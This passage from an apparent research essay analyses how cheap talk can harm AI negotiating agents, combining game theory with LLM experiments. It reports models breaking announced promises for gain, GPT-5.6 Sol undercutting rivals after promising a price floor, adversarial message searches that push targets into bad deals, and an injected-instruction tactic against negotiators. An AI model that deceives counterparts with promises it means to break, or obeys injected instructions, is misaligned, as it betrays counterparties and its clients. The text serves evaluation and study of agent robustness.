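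The agent gets 8 when the opponent hunts stag silently. It gets 9 if the opponent also makes the promise, and 7 if the opponent hunts hare without making it. When the opponent makes the promise and then hunts hare, the agent gets 0, whereas it would get 8 if the effects of the promise and the switch to hare added up.

One way to divide the loss between the promise and the switch to hare is to make the changes one at a time. Making the promise first raises the agent's payoff by 1, and switching to hare then lowers it by 9. Switching first lowers the payoff by 1, and making the promise then lowers it by 7. The promise is therefore either slightly helpful or very harmful, depending on the order. Averaging the two orders would attribute 3 of the loss to the promise and 5 to hunting hare. This rule is consistent, but nothing in the game justifies choosing it over other rules.

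The 100-split has the same structure. An offer of 5 is harmless without any talk, because the agent refuses it, and the argument is harmless if the opponent follows it with an offer of 50. Only the argument and the low offer together produce −25, so the agent could prevent the loss by either ignoring the argument or refusing every share below 30. Talk-induced loss is best understood as the extra damage an opponent can do once it is allowed to talk and can change its moves as well.

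### What an agent can guarantee with and without talk

Talk can cause a particular policy to lose a lot. But in a finite two-player game, adding stages of cheap talk doesn't change either player's security value, which is the best payoff that player can guarantee, provided that players can randomise and remember what they have seen.

To prove this, let *v* be the agent's security value in the base game. First, the agent can still guarantee *v* in the extended game by sending nothing, ignoring the opponent's messages, and using a base-game policy that guarantees *v*. The opponent can let its moves depend on its own earlier messages, but since the agent doesn't react to them, this is only another way of randomising. The opponent's moves therefore match those of some base-game strategy, and the agent's policy gets at least *v* against every such strategy.

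Second, the agent cannot guarantee more than *v*. By the minimax theorem, an opponent that cares only about lowering the agent's payoff has a base-game strategy that holds the agent to at most *v*. In the extended game, the opponent can play this strategy and ignore everything the agent writes. The agent's moves will then match those of some base-game policy, so the agent still gets at most *v*.

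The proof works because each side can ignore the other's messages. The security value is therefore the same with and without talk, which makes it a convenient reference payoff. Farrell and Rabin make a related point about equilibrium, that treating cheap talk as meaningless is always consistent with rationality, but they also call this attitude destructive. In the stag hunt, an agent that ignores promises and hunts hare is sure of at least 7 but never gets 9.

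The condition about memory is necessary. An agent that forgets what it saw earlier could write it in the chat and read it later, which might raise the payoff it can guarantee. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) shows that a team whose members know different things can be analysed as one forgetful player. Messages can help such a team for much the same reason, so an agent facing several opponents can do worse when those opponents can message each other.

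### Several opponents who can talk to each other

Celli and Gatti (2017), in *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games*, give an example in which an agent hides an object in one of ten boxes from two opponents. One opponent, the spy, sees which box the agent picks but can't open any. The other can open one box but doesn't know where the object is. If the agent picks a box at random and the opponents can't communicate, they find the object one time in ten, but if the spy can send the other opponent a message, they always find it.

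The first half of the proof fails here. A message lets the second opponent use information it lacks in the base game, so its moves no longer match any base-game strategy. Ignoring messages doesn't help the agent, because none of them are addressed to it. If the agent loses 1 when it is found, its security value falls from −0.1 to −1. An agent that hides at random has a talk-induced loss of 0.9.

Opponents can also benefit from talking when neither knows more than the other. In another of Celli and Gatti's examples, the opponents win only if they all choose the same box as the agent. With ten boxes, two opponents who guess separately at random succeed one time in 100. If they agree beforehand on a random box, they succeed one time in ten.

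Including the agent in every conversation may not solve the problem. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* includes a game in which one opponent privately sees a random bit and publicly announces a bit. The other opponent and the agent then each guess the original bit, and the opponents win only if their guesser is right and the agent is wrong. If the opponents cannot coordinate, they win at most a quarter of the time, because an announcement that helps one guesser helps the other equally. But they can secretly toss a coin before the game to decide whether the announcement will be true or reversed. Their guesser is then always right, while the agent hears the announcement but learns nothing from it and is right half the time, so the opponents win half of the games.

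There is a limit to what such talk can achieve. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) explains that opponents who can communicate enough become equivalent to a single player who coordinates their actions. The agent can therefore find its guarantee by treating them as one opponent who knows everything any of them knows. Celli and Gatti show that the difference communication makes can be arbitrarily large in specially built games, but it was extremely small in the random games they tested. In practice, the difference probably depends largely on whether one opponent knows something another could use, as when a supplier tells a buyer the lowest price a rival has accepted.

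### Three views of what to measure

Someone who follows Nash could say that messages are just actions and need no measure of their own. Nobody then has to decide whether an opening offer is a message or a move, and it doesn't matter that the loss has no separate talk and move parts, because nobody tries to divide it. This view is also correct about the definition, since an agent's exploitability in the extended game is the most it could lose. For agents that read English, though, this number can only be estimated, as a later section on training opponents describes, and evaluators are tempted to publish the base-game number because they can calculate it.

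That temptation is the main reason to want a separate measure. The rock-paper-scissors player that answers questions has a perfect score in the base game, and only its talk-induced loss of 1 reveals what this score misses. A separate measure also helps identify the problem. *Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?* compares language models with equilibrium predictions and with rational and adversarial opponents, and finds that they concede too much and are vulnerable to anchoring and strategic pressure. An agent can concede too much without receiving any messages, but some kinds of pressure require words, and a single score would combine these weaknesses. However, the measure depends on where one draws the line between messages and moves. It is also the difference between two estimates, so it overstates the danger of talk if the search for silent opponents is weak and understates it if the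 search for talking opponents is weak.

Wang and colleagues take a third view, that "adversarial behavior is defined by outcomes, not by surface form". Most of the messages their search discovered looked like ordinary negotiation, with appeals to urgency, procedure or plausible constraints. One told the target that its surplus was the total minus its share, so a smaller share was better. A filter for known attacks might well miss this message, which is a good reason to search for whatever lowers the target's payoff rather than work from a list of forbidden tactics.

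Taken literally, however, this definition is too broad, because it counts any behaviour that reliably pushes the target towards worse payoffs as a successful attack. An opponent who offers 30 instead of 50 without saying anything would count as an attacker, so the definition still needs a reference payoff.

The agent's owner also can't tell from outcomes alone what to repair. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, each turn already has a free-form message and a separate structured action, so they could repeat the search with the opponent's message field left empty, and nobody would have to judge the wording of messages. If the opponent still earned 65 from GPT-OSS-120B, the model would need a firmer price limit even if it learned to resist arguments.

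## When talk can harm a listener, according to game theory

The agent that accepts 5 in the 100-split would be safer if it stopped reading its messages. Every listener can do this, so a free message never makes a single decision-maker worse off on average, provided the decision-maker correctly understands how its messages come about.

To see why, let ω stand for whatever the listener doesn't know, such as its own cost, and let *u*(*a*, ω) be its payoff from action *a*. Then

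Σ over *m* of P(*m*) · max over *a* of E[*u*(*a*, ω) | *m*] ≥ max over *a* of E[*u*(*a*, ω)]

The left side is the average payoff of a listener that picks the best action after each message *m*. The right side is the average payoff of a listener that ignores messages. A listener that reads messages could still always choose the action it would have chosen without them. It chooses a different action only when it expects to gain, and because its expectations are correct, it gains on average.

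It can still lose on a particular occasion through bad luck. Suppose the earlier agent, whose cost is 0, 30 or 60 with equal chances, faces opponents who always offer 20 and say "it isn't 60" whenever that is true. When it hears this, the agent should accept the offer, which it would otherwise refuse. It gains 20 if the cost is 0 and loses 10 if the cost is 30, so it gains 5 on average.

If opponents say "it isn't 60" only when the cost is 30, an agent that reasons the same way loses 10 every time it hears the sentence. The sentence is true in both cases, but the agent loses in the second because it is wrong about when opponents say it.

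Talk can harm a listener who has wrong beliefs about the speaker. It can also harm a listener whose response doesn't come from beliefs at all, such as the agent in the original 100-split who knows its cost is 30 and accepts 5 anyway. Other players can also harm the listener by reacting to what the listener knows, even though the listener may have done nothing wrong.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1971 that public information can destroy insurance. Suppose one of two farmers will have a harvest worth 100 and the other nothing, and each is equally likely to be the lucky one. Each values an amount of money at its square root, so both dislike risk. If they agree beforehand to share, each gets 50, which is worth about 7.1 to them. If a reliable forecast arrives before they sign, the lucky farmer refuses to share. Each farmer then has an even chance of a value of 10 or 0, which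 averages 5. Neither could avoid this by ignoring the forecast, because the other would still act on it. But each farmer could guarantee only 5 even without the forecast, so a measure of exploitability based on the security value would not include this loss.

### The equilibrium in which nobody listens

When a speaker's words have nothing to do with the truth and the listener ignores them, neither can gain by changing its behaviour alone. The listener would learn nothing by paying attention, and the speaker cannot influence a listener who ignores it. Economists call this the *babbling equilibrium*, and Farrell and Rabin note that every game with cheap talk has one. In *Information Bargaining*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compare ignoring a speaker to walking away from a negotiation. The listener can do it without anyone's consent, and this fixes both sides' payoffs.

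Babbling, in which the listener ignores the speaker's messages, can lower the listener's payoff. In Farrell and Rabin's job interview example, a company has a demanding job and an undemanding one, and Sally is equally likely to have high or low ability. The company earns 1 from putting a high-ability Sally in the demanding job, 3 from putting a low-ability Sally in the undemanding one, and nothing from a mismatch. Sally also prefers the job that suits her. If she tells the truth and the company believes her, it earns 2 on average. If it ignores her, it always offers the undemanding job and earns 1.5 on average.

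Now suppose the demanding job pays so well that Sally wants it whatever her ability. She will claim high ability in either case. A company that believes her always gives her the demanding job and earns 0.5 on average, which is 1 less than if it had ignored her.

Farrell and Rabin call a message *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. "My ability is high" is self-signalling in the first version of the interview but not in the second. They suggest that a sensible listener starts from the ordinary meaning of the words and then asks why the speaker would want to be believed. In their view, the babbling equilibrium of the first interview is absurd, because the company would have to treat plain English as meaningless even though the speaker has no reason to lie.

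### A speaker who exaggerates a little

Most speakers have interests somewhere between these two Sallys. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that in equilibrium such a speaker reveals only a range in which the truth lies. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors in the original proof that these equilibria exist and supplied a correct one.)

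In the simplest case, a speaker knows the truth ω, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The speaker sends a message, and the listener then chooses a number *a*. The listener loses (*a* − ω)², so it wants *a* to match the truth. The speaker loses (*a* − ω − *b*)², so it wants *a* to be *b* higher than the truth. Suppose *b* is 0.1 and both sides know this.

Precise talk doesn't work between two players who both reason strategically. A speaker who wants the listener to choose a number 0.1 above the truth will add 0.1 if the listener believes reports. If the listener subtracts 0.1 to compensate, the speaker adds 0.2, and so on without end. Farrell and Rabin explain that vague talk avoids this problem because the speaker can exaggerate only by a large amount. Suppose the listener understands only "low" and "high", and responds with 0.15 and 0.65. A speaker who knows the truth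 is 0.2 wants the listener to choose 0.3. Saying "low" leads to a choice 0.15 below that, and saying "high" leads to one 0.35 above it, so the speaker honestly says "low".

To find where "low" should end, call the cut *t*. The listener responds with the middle of each interval, *t*/2 or (1 + *t*)/2. A speaker exactly at the cut must be indifferent between the two, so its favourite number, *t* + 0.1, must lie halfway between them:

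*t* + 0.1 = (1 + 2*t*)/4

This gives *t* = 0.3. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that each interval must be 4*b* (here 0.4) longer than the one below it. Three intervals are impossible because, even if the first had no length, the other two would have lengths of 0.4 and 0.8, which add up to more than 1.

A listener that guesses the middle of an interval of length ℓ has an average squared error of ℓ²/12, and the truth falls in that interval with probability ℓ. The listener's expected loss is therefore

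(0.3³ + 0.7³)/12 ≈ 0.031

A listener that ignores the speaker always chooses 0.5 and loses 1/12, or about 0.083.

Now consider a credulous listener that believes every report. The speaker reports ω + *b*, or 1 if that would go over the top of the scale. The listener is then too high by *b* whenever ω is at most 1 − *b*, and by 1 − ω above that. Its expected loss is

*b*²(1 − *b*) + *b*³/3 = *b*² − (2/3)*b*³

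With *b* at 0.1, this is about 0.009. Although the speaker misleads the credulous listener every time, that listener does better than both the one that ignores the speaker and the one in the two-interval equilibrium.

The result also holds for other small biases. In an equilibrium with *N* intervals, the listener loses 1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3. When *N* is at least 2, the second term alone is at least *b*², which is more than the credulous listener loses. When *b* is 0.25 or more, babbling is the only equilibrium, but believing the speaker is still better than ignoring it until *b* reaches about 0.33. Beyond that point, the exaggeration hurts the listener more than the information helps. At *b* = 0.5, the credulous listener loses 0.167, twice as much as if it had ignored the speaker.

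### Exploitable but better off

The speaker in these calculations pursues its own goal, which is close to the listener's. A speaker that wanted to harm the credulous listener as much as possible would say 0 whenever the truth was above 0.5, and 1 whenever it was below. The table gives expected losses for *b* = 0.1 against both kinds of speaker.

| Listener | Listener's loss, self-interested speaker | Speaker's own loss | Listener's loss, most harmful speaker |
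|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores every message | 0.083 | 0.093 | 0.083 |
| Chooses 0.15 or 0.65 | 0.031 | 0.041 | 0.286 |
| Believes every report | 0.009 | 0.0003 | 0.583 |

The security value is −0.083, because the listener can always choose 0.5 and a speaker can always be uninformative. Relative to that value, the credulous listener has an exploitability of 0.5, the equilibrium listener about 0.2, and the listener that ignores everything zero. Against the self-interested speaker, however, the credulous listener does best and the listener that ignores everything does worst, with the equilibrium listener in between. An exploitability score therefore can't be used to measure how well off a listener is.

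In this game, every listener that lets a message change its choice is exploitable to some degree, because only a choice of 0.5 guarantees a loss no higher than 0.083. An evaluator who trained an agent to have zero exploitability here would produce one that ignores every message.

Whether the exaggerating speaker has harmed the credulous listener depends on what the listener's result is compared with. Compared with silence, the listener gains 0.074. But a listener that knew this speaker always adds 0.1 would subtract it and avoid almost all of the credulous listener's 0.009 loss. The second comparison is closer to what people usually mean by being taken in, but it assumes that the speaker would keep adding 0.1 after the listener started subtracting it.

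### When some listeners are credulous

The standard theory assumes that players correctly anticipate each other's strategies, and several economists have asked what changes when some players are less sophisticated. Vincent Crawford's *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (2003) concerns messages about intentions between enemies, such as the Allies' pretence before D-Day that they would land at Calais. Some players in his model are strategic, while others follow fixed habits, such as always telling the truth or always believing what they hear.

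When some speakers are simple, a sophisticated listener can be fooled too. Suppose four attackers in five announce their real target out of habit and the fifth lies strategically. A defender that can't tell them apart should guard the announced target. It will be right 80% of the time, compared with 50% if it ignores the announcement, but the strategic liar will fool it every time. This is consistent with the benchmark, because the defender's beliefs are correct and it gains from listening on average.

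Credulous listeners change what speakers say. Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive Audience and Communication Bias*, add some chance that the listener believes everything. Speakers then inflate their claims. If the scale has a top, many inflated claims end up there, so messages reveal less about high values than about low ones. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, Lies, and Costly Talk*, show that if the scale has no top, speakers can reveal everything through inflated claims. Wary listeners work out the truth from these claims, while credulous ones are deceived.

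How much speakers inflate depends on how many listeners are credulous. Take the quadratic losses used above, on a scale with no limits in either direction, and let *q* be the probability that the listener is credulous. Suppose the wary listener expects every claim to be too high by *k* and subtracts it. A speaker who inflates by *x* then loses

*q*(*x* − *b*)² + (1 − *q*)(*x* − *k* − *b*)²

The best choice is *x* = *b* + (1 − *q*)*k*. In equilibrium the wary listener's correction is accurate, so *x* = *k*, which gives

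*k* = *b*/*q*

With a bias of 0.1, the speaker adds 0.1 if every listener is credulous, 0.2 if half are, and 1 if one in ten is. A credulous listener's loss is the square of the amount added, so it rises from 0.01 to 0.04 to 1, while a wary listener loses nothing. Credulous listeners lose more when they are rarer because the speaker adjusts its messages to the wary listeners. An agent that did well by trusting others in a market of trusting agents might do badly once most of the others learned to discount what they hear.

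Ying Chen's *Perturbed Communication Games with Honest Senders and Naive Receivers* (2011) allows for some honest speakers and some naive listeners. Exaggerated claims cluster near the top of the scale, and a strategic listener may react less strongly to a bolder claim than to a more modest one. An employer might reasonably read references this way if every exaggerating referee writes "the best student in ten years" and "very good" comes mostly from honest ones.

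Laboratory experiments suggest that people fall somewhere between credulous and strategic. Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, had pairs of people play a version of Crawford and Sobel's game. Speakers revealed less as their interests moved away from the listener's, as the theory predicts. But their messages were more informative than the most informative equilibrium allows, and listeners relied on them more than it predicts. Average earnings were still close to the equilibrium prediction, so the excess trust did not lead to large losses. Lore and Heydari (2026), in *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, distinguish credulity from the opposite mistake, overcautiousness, in which listeners give messages too little weight because they dislike risk or distrust people in general.

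Language models reveal even more. Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight models the speaker's role in the game above and collected 39,569 messages, with biases from 0 to 0.12. They scored how much the messages revealed on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). At a bias of 0.12, the models averaged 0.82, while the most informative equilibrium scores 0.18. Most models reported the truth plus their bias. Telling them to maximise their own payoff made a negligible difference.

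Such a model behaves like the exaggerating speaker in the worked calculation. A listener that took its messages at face value would be off by *b* each time, but one that had seen enough of them could subtract the bias and lose almost nothing. The listener in the experiment was a statistical program that could make this correction, so the results don't show how a language model would respond.

The models' honesty may not carry over to other settings. When the researchers told the models how many intervals the equilibrium has, the four reasoning models (which work through a problem before they answer) named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, while the other four almost never did. Naming intervals usually left the speakers worse off, because the statistical listener already knew how to correct their exaggeration. The researchers point out that their experiment doesn't show what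 these models would do when vagueness benefits the speaker.

### Whether a promise carries information

A further problem with talk about intentions is that speakers can change their plans after speaking. In the stag hunt described earlier, where hunting hare is safe and hunting stag yields more only if both hunters do it, one hunter might promise to hunt stag. Aumann (1990), in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing*, argued that this promise gives the other hunter no information and so should not change its mind, because a hunter would make the promise whichever animal it intended to hunt. A hunter who intends to hunt stag wants the other to hunt stag too, since it gets 9 with a partner and 0 alone. A hunter who intends to hunt hare also wants the other to hunt stag, since it then gets 8 instead of 7.

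Farrell and Rabin accept that the promise is not self-signalling, but they call it *self-committing*. If the speaker thinks the listener believes the promise, the speaker does best to keep it, for a payoff of 9 rather than 8. Farrell and Rabin "see the force of Aumann's argument" but suspect that talk would do a good deal to help the hunters cooperate.

GPT-5.6 Sol's promise to respect the price floor in Vending-Bench Arena was neither self-signalling nor self-committing. Sol stood to gain from being believed whatever it planned to do, and once its rivals believed it, it could make more money by undercutting them than by keeping the promise, at least in the short run. The rivals therefore had less reason to trust Sol than a hunter has to trust a partner.

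Farrell suggested in a 1988 paper that the order of events matters. Aumann's argument is compelling if the speaker has already chosen its move when it makes the promise, but less clearly so if it speaks before choosing.

*Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) tested both ideas with 252 people in Barcelona. In each round, one member of each pair marked their intended choice on a slip of paper, and then both members chose. Partners changed every round and never learned each other's identity. In three versions of the stag hunt, speakers promised the equivalent of stag 95% of the time and kept 94% of those promises. Both players hunted stag in 86% of all rounds, compared with 16% when nobody could send a message.

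Listeners were right to believe these promises. With payoffs of 9, 8, 7 and 0, a hunter should go after the stag only if the chance that its partner will do the same is above 87.5%. Speakers kept their promises more often than that, even though a self-interested speaker might have promised to hunt the stag whether or not it planned to.

Promises were much less reliable when speakers had to choose their move before writing the message. Speakers still promised stag 82% of the time, but only 57% of these promises were true. In the version Charness used, promises had to be true about 86% of the time to be worth believing. Both players hunted stag in 38% of rounds overall. Two groups of six hunted stag almost every time, two settled on hare, and two were still mixed after ten rounds.

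Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Speakers promised to cooperate in 71 of 90 rounds but kept only seven of those promises. Listeners cooperated after only six of them, so hardly anyone was fooled. Evidently, the fact that promises were written down does not by itself explain why speakers kept them and listeners believed them in the stag hunt.

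### How language models treat promises

Charness's listeners did well because they could tell from the payoffs which promises to trust. For a listener dealing with language models, which model is speaking may matter as much as the payoffs. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told each of nine models which action it had publicly announced and what the other players had announced, then asked what it would really do. They covered every combination of announcements in six one-round games with three to five players. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases, ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

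The average overstates how treacherous the models were. The experimenters assigned the announcements, so a model often had to choose between a foolish plan it had never made and a better one. In the volunteer's dilemma, for example, everyone suffers unless at least one player volunteers. A model that has announced it will volunteer can safely back out if another player has announced the same, but Shi and colleagues count this as a broken promise. Models took the chance to gain by breaking a promise 72.9% of the time when doing so would not harm the group, and 38.4% of the time when it would. The harmful breaches occurred mostly in games that offered no other way to profit from a broken promise.

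In the public goods game, each player has five tokens and announces how many it will contribute to a common pool. The experimenters multiply the pool by 1.5 and share it equally, so with three players each contributed token returns only half a token to its owner. GPT-5 broke its promise in 83% of cases, the rate one would expect from a player that always contributes nothing and so keeps its promise only when it announces zero, one of the six possible announcements. Qwen3-30B never broke its promise in this game. A listener could therefore rely completely on "I will contribute five" from Qwen3-30B but would learn nothing from the same announcement by GPT-5.

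Reading a model's explanation would not always reveal the difference. Another model, GPT-5.1, rated 20,428 of the explanations that accompanied broken promises. For most of the nine models, it rated the majority as showing little or no awareness of the promise.

Models can also be harmed as listeners. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, a one-word message raised cooperation in a four-player stag hunt from 0% to 96.7%. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, one of the four players always said "stag" and hunted hare, and the others chose stag 98% of the time in the first of five rounds. Their choice was reasonable because a successful hunt was worth 10 and hare a certain 3, so a 30% chance of success was enough to justify the risk.

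By the second round, everyone could see that one player had lied, yet the others still chose stag 43% of the time. In the fifth round, they chose it 38% of the time. The hunt could succeed only if all four players took part, so these models kept choosing stag after the evidence no longer supported it. Mixtral and DeepSeek models, which mostly switched to hare, earned 2.42 per round. Qwen and Llama models, which mostly persisted with stag, earned 0.45, about 2.5 less than the security value of 3 that hunting hare guaranteed.

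Suspicion also lowered payoffs. In another part of the experiment, there was no liar, but each player could see messages only from its two neighbours. When the researchers told the players about this restriction, all four hunted stag in 5% of rounds and the average payoff was 2.4. When the researchers mentioned neither the restriction nor the number of players, all four hunted stag every time and the average payoff was 10. The researchers suspect that the warning made the models treat the players whose messages they couldn't see as a risk. Models can also become warier when messages are harder to check. *Verification Required* (2026) compares a pair of models under different rules and finds that the listener became more paranoid and pessimistic as the speaker's claims became less credible.

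The benchmark at the start of this section assumes that a listener responds to a message's content. Some language models seem to respond to the mere presence of text. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, ran 19,200 ten-round games between pairs of agents, using four small models. They compared play with and without a one-sentence message before each move, in four games and six settings, such as business or international relations. Agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Average payoffs were higher with messages in all four games.

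Better coordination can't fully explain why messages helped. In one of the games, Harmony, the best action is the same whatever the other player does, so a listener doesn't need to know the other player's plans. Yet agents running on Qwen 2.5 7B switched actions in 99.8% of Harmony rounds without messages and only 9.3% with them. Lorè and colleagues say that a tendency not to repeat the last action would fit this pattern, though they didn't test this. Messages may have helped mainly by interrupting that tendency.

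The researchers also replayed recorded games with the last message changed and measured how likely the models were to switch. For Falcon 3 7B, a real message from the partner reduced expected switching by 4.4 percentage points, and irrelevant text reduced it by 4.8. For Qwen, the real message had a larger effect than the irrelevant text (12.9 points against 7.4), so its content mattered. When they presented the irrelevant text as a message from the partner, all four models switched more than they did with no message.

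No opponent in these games was trying to do harm, and the messages mostly helped. But the value-of-information argument doesn't rule out harm to a model whose choices change in response to irrelevant text, however accurate its beliefs about the speaker are.

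## Experiments that separate the effect of words from the effect of offers

When an agent gets a bad deal in a negotiation, the transcript contains both the messages it read and the offers it received. Researchers can't tell from the transcript which of them caused the loss, so they have to change the messages and see whether the result changes.

One way to separate the effect of words from the effect of offers is to run a set of negotiations with both messages and offers, then run the same scenarios with offers only. In the 100-split, the opponent could still propose any share but could no longer make its argument. Another way is to replay an episode with one sentence added or removed. Lorè and colleagues did something similar when they changed the last message in recorded games. In the 100-split, a researcher could keep the offer of 5, delete the argument and check whether the agent still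 accepts.

Switching off the message channel removes everything both sides would have said, including greetings and useful information, so it measures the net effect of having a conversation. Replaying a game with one sentence changed is more precise, but the change may also alter later offers, and the measured effect includes the effect of those offers. A language model's answers vary from run to run, so researchers need many pairs of runs with and without the changed sentence.

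Some test environments combine the advantages of both methods by having a program decide what the opponent offers while researchers vary only the wording around those offers. This avoids the risk that a model told to sound tougher will also demand more.

### Negotiating with numbers alone

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, compared negotiations with and without messages in a supply-chain game. A seller makes a product for 30 a unit and a buyer resells it for 60. They negotiate a quantity and a total payment, and only the buyer knows whether demand will be high or low. They take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each played both sides of 240 negotiations with messages. Each then played another 240 in which the agents could only exchange numerical offers and accept or reject them.

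The agents reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations with messages and 96.4% without, and they took slightly longer without them. They realised 95.4% of the largest possible joint surplus with messages and 92.8% without. Talking helped a little on average, and it helped weak models most. The least capable model from each company realised 91.0% on average with messages and 87.7% without, while the most capable ones realised 98.9% and 98.3%.

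The effect on who got the surplus was larger for some models. When GPT-5-mini bargained against itself, the buyer got 41.9% of the surplus with messages and 51.3% without, so conversation evidently shifted about nine percentage points from buyers to sellers. GPT-4o-mini buyers also did worse with messages. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro buyers did worse without them, and the other five models showed no detectable shift. The average over all nine models hardly changed, so anyone looking only at that average would conclude that messages don't affect how the surplus is divided.

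When models bargained with themselves and could send messages, buyers got an average of 70% of the surplus with Alibaba's Qwen models, 50% with Google's models and 40% with OpenAI's. Most of these differences persisted when the models exchanged only numbers, so they must come largely from how the models make and judge offers. What the agents knew about the cost of delay also mattered more than whether they could send messages. Buyers got 70.9% of the surplus when waiting was much more costly for the seller and 40.2% when it was much more costly for the buyer.

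In the version with messages, the weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. These should not be counted as losses from persuasion, because the buyer has to work out how many units it can expect to sell when demand is uncertain, and a weak model may miscalculate. Buyers, who had the harder calculation, made more of these mistakes than sellers.

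Words made even less difference in *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), where models haggled over a house with an asking price of $240,000. The buyer could pay at most $235,000 and the seller needed at least $225,000. The researchers ran 100 negotiations with each of four small OpenAI models playing both sides, and compared the results with earlier data on people. The table shows the median price with free conversation and with offers only.

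| Bargainers | Free conversation | Offers only |
|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | $230,000 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | $228,000 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $226,000 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 |

No median differs by more than $500, but this is weak evidence that words are harmless. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini typically settled at $225,000 even without talking, which left the seller with none of the surplus. Messages could then lower the seller's result only by getting it to accept less than its limit. Medians can also miss rare bad outcomes, since the median could have stayed at $225,000 even if one conversation in ten had ended with the seller taking far less than its limit.

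The instructions may also have produced some of this pattern. In the buyer prompts that Shah and colleagues print for a later part of their study, the buyer's target price is $225,000. If the main experiment used the same target, buyers who opened at that price were following instructions, and it isn't surprising that conversation made no difference.

### The same offers in different words

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, kept the channel open and controlled the counterpart instead. In their test, TERMS-Bench, the counterpart is a program with a hidden price limit, a level of urgency, and a stance that is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. In each round, the program chooses a price, accepts or walks away. GPT-5.2 puts the decision into words only after it is made, so the wording can't change it. In some versions of the counterpart,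 the tone of the messages gives clues to its stance. The researchers muted these clues in matching versions.

Thirteen models each played the same 1,800 episodes, and all of them obtained less of the surplus when the tone was informative. The difference ranged from 0.9 percentage points for GPT-5.4 to 6.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, and was statistically significant for nine of the models. Claude Opus 4.6 still obtained the largest average share of the surplus, 69%, so an agent can bargain well and still be sensitive to tone.

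A listener that correctly understands how messages are produced doesn't lose on average by reading them, so these agents seem to have reacted in the wrong way. Zhang and colleagues suggest that friendly messages led them to concede too much, while pressure made their bargaining brittle. Better information about the counterpart might not have helped. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the exact probabilities of the counterpart's hidden characteristics after each round closed only 1% of the gap between its result and a near-optimal policy's. GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse with the probabilities than without them.

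A reference price seems to offer some protection. In a version based on Amazon price histories, agents could see a typical price for the product, and the penalty from informative tone shrank for all eleven models tested. An agent that can compare offers with an outside figure has less need to judge them by how the other party sounds.

The study compares revealing messages with muted ones, so it doesn't show that agents would have earned more without messages. It also found little sign of serious losses. In some episodes, no price fell within both sides' limits, so an agent could make a deal only by going beyond its own. Twelve of the thirteen models never did so, and Qwen3.6-Plus did so in about 0.2% of these episodes. But the counterpart's messages only stated its decisions, and it never looked for an argument that would persuade an agent to give up its limit.

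Liu used the same approach to test specific tactics. In Liu's benchmark, 17 models represented a client in 205 situations, such as a refund dispute or the sale of a bicycle. Each situation had seven versions. In the control version, the counterparty was cooperative. Four others kept the control's schedule of concessions and changed only what the counterparty said, and the last two also changed how it bargained. The table shows how each tactic changed the rate of *faithful success*, in percentage points. A faithful success means reaching the right outcome without breaking the client's limit, acting without permission or revealing confidential information. The average rate against the cooperative counterparty was 38%.

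| Tactic | What changes | Faithful success | Episodes with a breach of duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low offers and slow concessions | Offers | −7 | +6 |
| Stonewalling | Offers and words | −9 | +3 |
| Asking for private information | Words | −3 | +4 |
| False deadline | Words | 0 | +1 |
| Injected instruction | Words | −12 | +16 |
| Invented legal or policy limit | Words | +1 | 0 |

The injected instruction did more harm on average than either bargaining tactic. It lowered faithful success for all 17 models, and changes in the counterparty's concessions can't explain this. The false deadline and the invented limit had no detectable effect. However, these results apply to Liu's particular wording, and a more convincing story may still mislead a model that resists a template about company policy.

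An agent that gives away its client's passport number fails on faithful success even if it gets a good price, so we can't tell from a 12-point fall in that measure how much of the surplus the clients lost.

### The price of one sentence

Liu isolated the financial loss from revealing a client's limit by replaying negotiations with one added sentence, in which the agent states the lowest amount its client will accept. The scale runs from 0 for a deal at the client's limit to 1 for the best deal a faithful agent could get. A careful rule-based agent scored 0.70 on average, but 0.00 when it used the same strategy with the added sentence. Both the agent and the counterparty followed fixed rules, so the added sentence caused the entire drop.

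Liu then repeated the test with two language models. The sentence appeared at the end of the agent's first message, but only in the version the counterparty saw. The agent never saw this disclosure, so it could react only to the counterparty's changed behaviour. Over 1,292 pairs of negotiations for each model, the average score fell from 0.19 to −0.01 for Gemma-4-E4B and from 0.10 to −0.02 for Qwen3.5-4B.

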